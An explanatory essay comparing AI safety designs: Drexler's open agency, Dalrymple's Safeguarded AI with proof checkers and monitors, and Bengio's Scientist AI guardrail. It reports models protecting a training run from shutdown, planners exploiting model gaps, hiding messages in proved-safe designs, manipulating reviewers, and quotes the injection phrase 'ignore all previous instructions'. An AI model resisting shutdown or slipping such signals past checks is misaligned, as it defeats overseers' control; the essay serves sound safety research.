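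The argument about resources works only if spending counts against the executor. If developers reward it only for finishing, a larger budget helps it, and one reader of the post predicted "immense optimization pressure" to obtain one. An executor may also resist interruption in order to finish. In experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models sometimes protected a training run from shutdown, even though the run was a bounded job by any ordinary standard. A deadline limits but doesn't eliminate what an executor can gain from misbehaving.

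The tasks also have to stay bounded, which means they have an end, as laying foundations does and keeping a factory profitable does not. A company could drift from bounded tasks to open-ended ones by renewing an executor's assignment every month and letting it keep its notes.

Drexler lists several other ways for goal-seeking to arise. A model might learn it through reinforcement learning in an environment, or from the goal-seeking people in its training text. Designers might build a system that maintains goals over time, and a corporation might use AI to maximise profit. He calls these risks contingent because they depend on particular conditions and design choices. He adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. But companies now routinely use a great deal of reinforcement learning, one of the conditions he lists, to make agents.

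Limiting the time a planner has to write a plan doesn't limit the plan's effects, a problem Shah conceded about CAIS. Safety in an open agency therefore depends on the critics and directors who read the plan.

A revision clause is useful only if someone other than the executors can withhold their funding or cut off their access. One of Drexler's readers remarked that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many components, but their goals can be very hard to change.

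### Trusting the structure

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Drexler had published by mid-January 2026, brings together 27 articles written over two years. It is about what people could do with AI that can design, build and deploy complex systems at enormous scale. Drexler presents the open agency, which he now calls an "agency architecture", as a way to use such AI without losing control of it.

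Drexler compares the open agency model with a space programme. No single person understands or controls every part of a Moon mission, yet the spacecraft reach the Moon. Institutions manage this by delegating authority and reviewing the results, without controlling what their staff privately think or want. Drexler claims that AI can work the same way, and that trustworthiness comes from the structure of tasks and governance. Nobody would have to guarantee that every component is reliable, because no component would be critical. If he is right, people could put very capable AI to work on safety problems before they know how to align it.

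This argument has some merit. A company requires two signatures on a large cheque because either signer might be dishonest, and the rule works without anyone finding out which one is.

But some parts of an agency look critical. If the software that enforces the £6 million limit fails, the foundations executor no longer has a limit. If the directors approve a dangerous plan, the executors start work on it, and the monitors may only notice once something has gone wrong. Human institutions also have safeguards outside their formal structure, since employees sometimes refuse illegal orders and most fear being imprisoned.

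Drexler thinks AI systems can be more stable and easier to steer than people, who bring their own ambitions to work. That may well be true, but his argument was supposed to depend less on the properties of the component AI systems.

The directors are also a weak point because planners compete for their approval, and a company will probably keep using the planners whose proposals it likes. Drexler worries less about AI that fights for survival than about AI that becomes very good at giving people what they appear to want. A planner that has learned to please directors could do a lot of damage without leaving its role.

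In *The Resource Frame* he says that the structure reduces risk without eliminating it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he warns that incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous, so the world would also need stable defences.

### Complaints about missing mechanisms

Many of the comments under Drexler's 2023 post asked how an agency would work. One reader wanted to know how it would decide what to tell customers, which projects to fund, or how to power a swarm of nanobots. Another asked what the proposal added beyond giving an organisation AI tools, which was already happening.

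A longer comment called the proposal technically ungrounded and said Drexler had made a straw man of the single agent, since developers can give one agent a budget, have it write down its plans, and put a human gatekeeper in front of it. This is partly right, because none of those measures requires an agency. But a budget restrains an agent only if something else controls the money, and a written plan helps only if somebody else checks it, so a developer who adds those controls has already built part of an agency.

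The same commenter argued that a readable plan isn't enough in either design because it might be deceptive, so researchers would also have to examine the model's activations from when it produced the plan.

Another objection was that choosing one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even if the directors could read four billion plans, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of detail. The planners would therefore determine nearly everything in the plan. The reader suggested generating plans in pairs and having the directors choose the better one in each pair, which would give two billion bits from the same four billion plans.

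The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the brief and the written criticism, which can give a planner far more information than the choice alone. Vetoing a plan also takes very little information, and the veto may be the directors' most important safety tool. The objection does show that generating many plans and picking a favourite is a poor way to get the details right.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* drew harsher complaints. Some readers found it nearly unreadable and said it offered large metaphors instead of mechanisms. A few blamed AI writing. Drexler discloses that Anthropic's Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he then steered the drafts and edited the result.

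Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, defends it in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He admits that the writing is abstract and dense and that Drexler avoids some questions, but he thinks most people who dismiss the work have replaced its claims with simpler ones. In his view, Drexler is showing people what AI they could build so that they can choose better, rather than predicting how they will build it or quite prescribing how they should. Cotton-Barratt advises readers to try the ideas on concrete cases and work out the implications for themselves.

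He also lists questions that Drexler mostly does not address, including what happens when people want agents anyway, how much power will go to the few companies that can afford very large models, and which technical work would be most valuable.

Drexler acknowledges in *The Resource Frame* that he hasn't provided detailed architectures or explained how they would handle specific failures. He thinks the burden of proof still favours him, because his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some architectures avoid it. This is a reasonable defence of the essays as a guide to the options, though it won't help an engineer who has to build one. But the easiest way to show that some architectures avoid dangerous autonomy is to specify one in enough detail for other people to attack it, and he has not yet done so.

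## A world model, a specification and a verifier: from the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as "davidad", had tried to specify such a design before Drexler's 2023 post. In his scheme, an AI that nobody needs to trust proposes a way of acting and gives a mathematical proof that acting this way is safe enough. A small, trusted program checks the proof before the system may act. The proof is always about a model of the world, so most arguments over the scheme are about how good that model can be.

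### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post from December 2022, divides the work among three groups of components. The first learns a world model from scientific data and helps people express what they want, the second uses that model and those wishes to make plans, and the third acts in real time. Dalrymple cited MuZero, a game-playing system with a similar separation, as evidence that one network trained end to end isn't always the most capable design. MuZero's world model wasn't trained to be readable, though, and Dalrymple admitted that his goal of a world model people could understand in full was more speculative.

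In the detailed version, AI "modellers" write formal descriptions of the world, and people review the changes much as programmers review code. "Elicitors" help people state their wishes in the same formal language. To find gaps early, some modellers search for chains of events that the model allows but that would astonish a scientist, and some elicitors search for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate. Reinforcement learning then produces policies that do well in the model, and a solver picks a compromise between the stakeholders, who decide whether to deploy it.

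The aim was enormous. Dalrymple wanted a system that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, and he imagined its top-level policy running for some number of decades. The plan depended on four hypotheses:

1. People can build, and fully understand, a world model accurate enough for the job.
2. There is a readable list of conditions that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely.
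3. Algorithms can check a trained policy against those conditions.
4. A time limit can keep a capable policy from locking in its own arrangements for good.

He thought that if any of these were false, people would find out before deployment, and the project would fail without doing harm. That seems optimistic for the first, because a policy that exploits an unnoticed flaw in the model will pass every check that relies on the model.

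Dalrymple has since marked the post as largely outdated. Its successor is Safeguarded AI, the programme he set up at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

### Three parts and a certificate

In 2024 Dalrymple, Nora Ammann and others reduced the idea to three parts in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann summarises the parts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

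The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty: the kind where engineers know the odds, as with a fair die, and the kind where they don't, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The second kind requires a set of models, and the guarantee has to hold in every one. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is vague, but it can still be true, and it may be all a proof needs. She calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and probably for some things that can't.

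In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024) explains why he wanted proofs and not just tests. Developers usually test a model on a finite list of questions. If it misbehaves, they learn something, but if it doesn't, they learn very little about the questions they left out. A proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions.

The programme would build most of the components by adapting copies of the most capable general models, called frontier models.

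| Component | What trains it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling assistants | Fine-tuning of roughly human-level models in the new modelling language | Proposed changes to the world model and specification, for people to review |
| Controller | A loop like reinforcement learning, which can include cases where earlier versions broke the specification | A trained network, to the proof searcher |
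| Proof searcher | Fine-tuning of a model that may be far more capable than people | A certificate, to the checker |
| Proof checker | None: it is an ordinary program with its own formal proof of correctness | Acceptance, or an error message or counterexample |

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a huge number is hard, but anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying. A barrier certificate, which is used for physical systems, assigns a number to every state the system could be in. The checker confirms that this number is below zero where the system starts, never rises above zero as the system runs, and is above zero in every dangerous state. Together these conditions rule out reaching a dangerous state, so the checker doesn't have to follow each possible future separately.

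This is why the proof searcher doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it underperforms or is adversarial, it may fail to produce a certificate, but a correct checker will reject a false one. In his 2022 post, Dalrymple planned to use clever AI only where it could affect how long the checking takes, not whether the result is right.

An accepted certificate doesn't settle the matter, because a group of stakeholders still decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

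### A battery on an island

Dalrymple's example of a specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Suppose an island has one large generator, a spare that starts slowly, and a battery that can carry the island until the spare is running. If the battery sits full and idle, a generator failure never causes a blackout. The owners want an AI controller to make money by buying and selling power, which will sometimes leave the battery too low. The specification, for each day of operation, is

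*P*ₘ(blackout with the controller, and none if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000, for every model *m* in the set.

At exactly that limit, the controller would cause one extra blackout about every 27 years.

The engineers think the generator fails on between 0.1% and 1% of days and don't want to guess further, so the set contains a model for every value in that range. In every model, failures are independent of the battery's charge, so the added risk is the chance of a failure multiplied by the share of the time the battery is too low. Controller A leaves it too low 2% of the time, and the more cautious controller B does so 0.5% of the time.

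| Chance that the generator fails on a given day | Added blackouts per 10,000 days, controller A | Added blackouts per 10,000 days, controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (in the set) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.2% (in the set) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1% (in the set) | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3% (outside the set) | 6 | 1.5 |

Controller A does not meet the specification because it fails in one of the models. Someone who considered the first three rows equally likely would instead average them, get 0.87 for A, and approve it.

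Controller B passes, and the last step of its certificate is short. The risk rises with the failure rate, so the checker only needs to check the worst case, 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which is half the limit. The difficult part, which falls to the proof searcher, is proving that the battery is too low at most 0.5% of the time, because that depends on everything the neural network might do.

The specification is also conservative. If controller A prevented five other blackouts for every one it caused, it would still fail, because the formula doesn't count harm prevented.

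Suppose the generator is older than the records suggest and fails on 3% of days. Controller B then causes 1.5 added blackouts per 10,000 days, which is over the limit. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a set of islands that doesn't include this one.

A subtler and more damaging error is to assume that generator failures and low battery charge are unrelated. During a heatwave, air conditioning pushes up the price of power, so the controller sells power from the battery just when the generator is most likely to overheat. Suppose the generator fails on only 1% of days and the battery is low only 0.5% of the time, but 30% of the failures happen while the battery is low. The added risk is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, thirty times the limit, even though both of the engineers' figures were correct.

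The engineers could drop that assumption and allow any relationship between the two. But the set would then include a model in which the generator fails every time the battery is low, so controller B's worst case becomes 50 added blackouts per 10,000 days. To pass, a controller would have to keep the battery charged more than 99.99% of the time, which leaves little to sell. The more uncertainty the engineers allow for, the more performance they give up. The approach works only if a set that includes an accurate model of the island can still allow a useful controller.

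### Switching to a backup

Proving properties of a large network in advance may be too hard, so Dalrymple also describes a check that runs while the system operates. It needs a backup controller that does nothing except keep the system safe. Before each action, the main controller must have a proof that the backup could very probably recover afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The switch is safe because the proof from the previous step already showed that the backup could very probably recover from the current state. On the island, the backup would stop trading and recharge the battery.

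But the backup's proof uses the same world model, so it has the same gaps. Dalrymple therefore also wants a monitor that checks incoming data for anything that doesn't fit the model.

Such a monitor should detect a broken sensor quickly but would be much slower with rare events. If the generator fails on 3% of days, the engineers can expect three failures in the first 100 days. But they would see three or more about 8% of the time even if the true rate were 1%, so they couldn't conclude much. And the monitor might not detect the heatwave problem until the first heatwave.

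Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, liked the idea of run-time monitoring. But in a comment under Ammann's reply to the critics, he remarked that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. His remark does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for something that needs a backup.

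### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann considers two critiques especially substantial: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and a talk by Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson's basic point is that proofs are about symbols. When engineers verified the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software, they proved that the program had no internal design errors, but nothing about the landing itself or whether a transistor would fail on the way down. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

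He thinks the most worrying AI threats are far harder to model than a landing. Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about its starting point, and scientists at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

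Defenders have three replies. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so nobody has to promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, so it doesn't have to simulate every cell. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, gave the third reply in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He would have a biosafety board list safe DNA sequences instead of asking a machine to work out which ones are dangerous. The proof would then only have to show that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything that isn't on the list.

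Omohundro's idea is sensible and could probably work for a synthesiser, but it avoids the biological questions by leaving them to the board. Dickson was responding to a more ambitious example in the position paper, in which the proof itself would bound the risk that a given sequence has harmful uses.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A cautious model would have to allow that a person might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, and it wouldn't support many useful proofs.

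Dalrymple's criteria for the first applications avoid most of these problems. He wanted areas where scientists already understand the system, where small measurement errors don't ruin the predictions, and where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. Electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks meet these criteria, but new viruses and political persuasion don't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

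Hatfield-Dodds's best objection may be that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. A certified battery controller would be a real achievement, but it would be weak evidence that the same method can contain a system that writes, persuades and does research. He also called the whole agenda "vaporware". Another commenter thought that was premature, because the position paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had only just begun.

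Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer would have to rule out manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. In her 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats this as unfinished work and writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system they are dealing with.

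### Who writes the specification?

On the island, somebody has to choose the figure of 1 in 10,000 and decide whether a ten-second flicker at the hospital counts as a blackout. If the specification mentions only blackouts, the checker would accept a controller that pushes up the price of power every evening.

Under his 2022 post, Dalrymple answered the question of why people should use a formal specification, rather than simply say whether a plan looks good, when they are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replied that people's informal judgements are inconsistent and may change when the same situation is described differently. He wanted the specification to be a cautious set of conditions that rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a decent minimum, such as everyone keeping at least their previous standard of living, rather than a full account of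 what people value. He compared this to the development of law, which draws bright lines around definitely bad things.

As for length, he noted that Google's code runs to billions of lines and that each line had been reviewed by at least three people. This is encouraging about how much people can review, but reviewed software still has plenty of bugs.

In the founding document for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple proposed a "sociotechnical gate", a process in which diverse groups would discuss acceptable risks, negotiate their differences and approve or refuse each deployment. He also acknowledged that a recipe for making AI reliably follow any specification would work for a malicious one, so he wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment with strict control over what was published.

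This part of the scheme has no mathematical safeguard. Ammann writes that as checking becomes more automatic, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A perfect checker would make reading them carefully more important.

### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares had put a dilemma to Drexler about dividing AI into services. If none of the pieces captures what makes intelligence powerful, they will be too weak to matter. If one of them does, that piece poses the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple discussed the objection in the comments under his post.

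He accepted the second half. In his design the planning component gets "enough AGI", and the specification and the checks keep it directed at the right objective. He also didn't mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could happily defer to forever. He meant his design to hold off a catastrophe while other people worked on that problem.

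One commenter thought this misdescribed the problem. The commenter saw the hard part as building any system that gains the understanding people lack for some impressive real-world task without killing everyone in the process. That could go wrong while the AI is still constructing the world model, before there is a proof to check. The reply in the thread was that the modelling step would mostly organise existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, where the checks apply.

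Dalrymple's answer works well against a planner with bad motives, because those motives don't matter if the proof is correct and the world model is accurate.

It is weaker against a planner that is simply very good at searching. Another commenter, who tried to summarise the plan in plain words, noted that anything capable of finding such a policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". In the island example, this pressure requires no malice. A search for profitable controllers will favour ones that empty the battery on hot evenings, because the model includes the money but not the danger. A powerful search will probably find controllers like these where a weak one might miss them, so an omission from the model becomes more dangerous as the planner improves.

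The set of models is the defence against harmful tricks. Dalrymple hopes that for any such trick, at least one model in the set will reveal the harm, so that the trick fails the test. The commenter thought the proposal relied heavily on this hope, and that if the hope is sound, there should be a toy example small enough for everyone to see it working. Dalrymple apparently agreed, and said such an example was on his list.

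A planner could also bypass the checker by manipulating the people who read its output. Supporters of the approach have acknowledged that a malicious system could hide messages in irrelevant details of a design that it has correctly proved safe. Penalising needless complexity might help, but a system can also manipulate people by leaving things out.

### The change of course

ARIA published the founding document in February 2024 and began the programme that summer, with funding that eventually reached £59 million. The programme aimed to show that a certified AI controller, or a tool for advising human operators, could outperform existing methods in at least one real industry. Dalrymple's larger hope was that the leading developers might agree to use powerful AI only in this way if the method could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than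 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

A single non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million for the machine-learning part. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund seemed likely to arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that they would probably choose no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

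The money went to the tools instead: the modelling language, the checker and the software that helps people review both. Dalrymple expected AI companies to train their models on such tools, because a proof has to cover every case and is therefore harder to fake than a passing test score. (A model could still prove something useless if the specification is bad.)

His forecast about proofs looks right, because general models have become very good at writing them. But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with theorem proving. He doubted it would help nearly as much with modelling the world and specifying what people want, and ARIA's decision doesn't resolve that doubt.

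The second change was to the applications, where ARIA turned to cybersecurity and dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, although the existing first-round projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which no longer applied. In that case, a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

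In her new thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will now try to make society more resilient. Without such agreement, even a perfect gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners choose to use one.

Software is much easier to prove things about than an island or a human body, because engineers can describe exactly what a program should do. A good precedent is a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which built formally verified components that withstood sustained attack by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

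Hatfield-Dodds had said before the pivot that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though he later allowed that it could be part of one. Other commenters replied that better security could stop a hostile state from stealing a powerful model and help developers keep their own AI under control. Both uses are valuable, but they protect the software around an AI system and don't prove anything about what the system itself will do.

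The results so far are modest. One team, working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA's first call for cybersecurity projects was open until 1 July 2026, and it now accepts proposals on a rolling basis for security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build.

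The programme is due to end in late 2027, and some of its basic assumptions are still unsettled. The original attraction was that nobody would have to trust the AI doing the work. Ammann still wants to avoid trusting the AI blindly, but she writes that how much it can help people depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

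## Scientist AI: the components and how they are trained

Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, is a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Dalrymple wanted a small, trusted program to check the work of an untrusted AI, whereas Bengio wants the trusted component to be an AI as well. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build Scientist AI.

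### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two components. A world model generates theories to explain a body of data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

Suppose the data are hospital records and a doctor asks whether a new drug damages the liver. The world model might generate one theory that the drug is toxic and another that hospitals mostly gave it to people whose livers were already failing. The inference machine would weigh both theories and return a probability that the drug causes liver damage.

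In the 80,000 Hours interview *Yoshua Bengio on making AI honest and safe*, Bengio argues that both stages of a language model's training, imitation and reinforcement learning, can give it goals that nobody chose. For instance, imitation may pass on the human urge to stay alive. A Scientist AI would learn to explain why people write what they do, rather than to imitate their writing.

Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it for research, including designing experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. AI researchers could use it to help them build superintelligent systems more safely, a job that Bengio and colleagues considered especially risky to give to agents.

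They also expected more computing power to make a Scientist AI safer. Its training would have a single best solution, which would be an honest set of probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution.

By 2026 LawZero had reworked the two components. A neural network called the Predictor now supplies the probabilities, and its knowledge of the world is mostly implicit. A second model, the Explainer, writes out hypotheses and arguments for the Predictor to judge. (LawZero's March 2026 overview calls them the estimator and the generator.)

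### Which parts of agency the design limits

That overview, *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, all else equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

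Fornasiere and colleagues think that removing any one of a system's intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness would make it much less dangerous. They want to keep the intelligence, so their design limits the other two. The Predictor can only return probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment to decide between them.

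The Scientist AI proposal uses a strict standard for having no goals. A classifier that learns only to match the evidence meets it, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does not, even if they have a good reason, as a hospital might for missed tumours. In a Scientist AI, that kind of caution has to go into the code around the Predictor, where people can see it.

### Turning claims into evidence

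The 2026 design first changes the training data, because ordinary text causes two problems for a system meant to learn what is true. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their sentences also learns how they pursue their goals. The second problem is that much of what people write is false.

The solution is contextualization, which replaces a claim X with a record that source S said X, along with details such as the date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society FAQ, which stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The claim is false, but it is true that the FAQ made it. The record therefore enters the data as a "communication act", and the truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the system can't observe and has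 to infer.

If the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would become more likely to generate the same claim. A Scientist AI would search for the best explanation of the posts. The design requires the Explainer to include a flat Earth as one candidate, so the Predictor always has to assign a probability to it as well as to other explanations, such as a group of people who share a false belief.

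Suppose, for illustration, that the measurements in the data put the odds of a flat Earth at one to a million, and that a person is twice as likely to post "the Earth is flat" if it is flat than if it isn't. One post should then double the odds, to two to a million. If twenty people had each investigated independently, their posts should multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, making them roughly even. But if all twenty belong to one society and copy its FAQ, the last nineteen posts should add almost nothing, and the odds should stay near two to a million.

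Attributing claims to sources isn't enough, because the system also has to learn which sources copy each other. The names, dates and venues in the records could help, and Bengio and colleagues expect the system to use them to judge how reliable each source is.

Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proved statements count as facts, and they have their own format. By that rule, "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" should be recorded as a claim researchers have made, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives it as an example of a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues do allow the designers to treat some scientific statements as facts, so someone has to decide which ones.

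Contextualization might also help against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI reads. A web page containing "ignore all previous instructions" would become a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that an attacker could target the contextualization software.

### What the Predictor estimates

The Predictor trains on these records. A query consists of a statement *y* and some context *x* that the Predictor should take as true. It returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability of *y* given *x*. In LawZero's example, *y* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the estimate is 0.05.

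The number it should return is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same records. This reasoner would start with every possible causal account of the world, giving more weight to simpler ones. It would then shift the weight towards the accounts that explain the records best, and answer each question by averaging over them. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian posterior, and the paper writes it as

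*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *P*₀ is the prior, the set of weights before any data, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. There are too many possible accounts to compute *P*ₙ exactly, so the network has to approximate it.

Even a Predictor that matches *P*ₙ perfectly could be wrong. If the records contain little about a new virus, *P*ₙ will be uncertain or mistaken about it, and so will the Predictor. "Honest" in this design means that the probabilities depend only on the evidence, the prior and the kinds of account the system can consider, not on the effects the answer might have.

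During training, an objective *J* measures how far Q is from *P*ₙ. *J* must be zero if the two agree on every query and positive if they don't. Bengio and colleagues leave its exact formula open. Training must also satisfy consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a Predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world.

The network starts from random parameters, because LawZero thinks a random network is very unlikely to contain a coherent goal. Starting from an existing language model would be quicker, but that model has already learned to imitate people.

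However, contextualization doesn't remove the information needed for imitation. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could in principle recover a language model's predictions by asking the Predictor which word comes next in a document. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore limit the public to questions in the factual format and exclude questions about how agents would behave, because a user could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

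### Why the Explainer can be untrustworthy

The Predictor can answer a question directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast human intuition. It can also work through an argument, with the Explainer proposing statements that may be relevant to the question.

Suppose the county's engineer asks whether her footbridge will need repainting within ten years, and the Predictor's direct answer is 10%. The Explainer then proposes the statement "the supplier's coating is thinner than the specification". The Predictor gives this a probability of 20%. It puts the chance of repainting at 90% if the coating is thin and 10% if it isn't. The combined answer is

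0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A real question might involve many such statements. Twenty of them have more than a million combinations of true and false, so the system would average over a sample of these combinations. It can also show the engineer the statements it used.

A perfect Predictor would give the same answer both ways, so the disagreement between 10% and 26% means that at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Bengio and colleagues want training to remove inconsistencies like this while fitting the Predictor to the records.

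The same calculation shows why a dishonest Explainer might do little harm. For any statement *z*,

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *P*(not *z* | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, not *z*).

If the Predictor's probabilities were exactly right, nothing the Explainer proposed could change the answer, though bad proposals would waste computing time. If it proposed that the coating was twice as thick as specified, for example, the Predictor would give that a low probability and the average would come out the same.

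A good Explainer improves the answer only because a real Predictor makes mistakes, and those mistakes also leave some room for a misleading argument.

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. They compare the two to provers and verifiers in complexity theory. People can tolerate a powerful, dishonest prover because they trust the verifier's procedure, as with Dalrymple's proof searcher and checker.

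In a standard illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of her two balls is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. By repeating the test, she can therefore check his claim without seeing the colours or trusting him.

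The colour-blind verifier's procedure is proven to work against every possible liar, but nobody has a comparable proof that the Predictor, a neural network, will judge every argument correctly. LawZero can safely use an untrustworthy Explainer only if the Predictor is reliable, even on arguments that happen to exploit its weak points.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

A scaffold controls what happens to the Predictor's answer. Before releasing the answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The designers choose the harm and how much added risk to accept.

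In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that telling the user this will lead to harm. The scaffold withholds the 55% estimate and returns the symbol "noprediction".

The decision to release an answer depends on the risk of harm if the user doesn't get one, which LawZero doesn't give. Bengio and colleagues measure the rise in the log-odds of harm, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk without an answer is 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 3.7. If the risk is already 29%, because the user will probably make the toxin anyway, the rise is only 0.05. If the threshold were 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer in the first case and release it in the second.

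Using log-odds also makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises the risk of a pandemic from one in a million to one in ten thousand increases the log-odds by 4.6, more than the toxin answer does, although the probability rises by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Some forecasts affect the event they are about. A bank's customers might panic if they saw an 80% forecast of its failure and stay calm if they saw 5%, so either number could turn out to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between such answers using explicit criteria that people audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the less dangerous answer.

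The fallback is to give no answer, but Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail on an agent needs a conservative default action instead, which someone would have to design separately. The same Predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm, so one gap in its knowledge of toxins could cause errors in both.

### What LawZero has built

Much of the 2026 design is still a list of conditions for a future system to meet.

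| Component | What trains it | What it passes on | What the 2026 paper provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualization software | Not specified | Labelled records, for the Predictor to train on | Requirements and examples, but no algorithm |
| Predictor | An objective that is lowest when its answers match the posterior | Probabilities, to the scaffold | The target, conditions on the objective, and arguments for accuracy and safety |
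| Explainer | Training to propose hypotheses that help explain the data | Statements, for the Predictor to judge | Its role, and a rule that it must consider whether each claim is true |
| Scaffold | None: it is ordinary code | An answer or "noprediction" | The test for harm, and a requirement for audited criteria |

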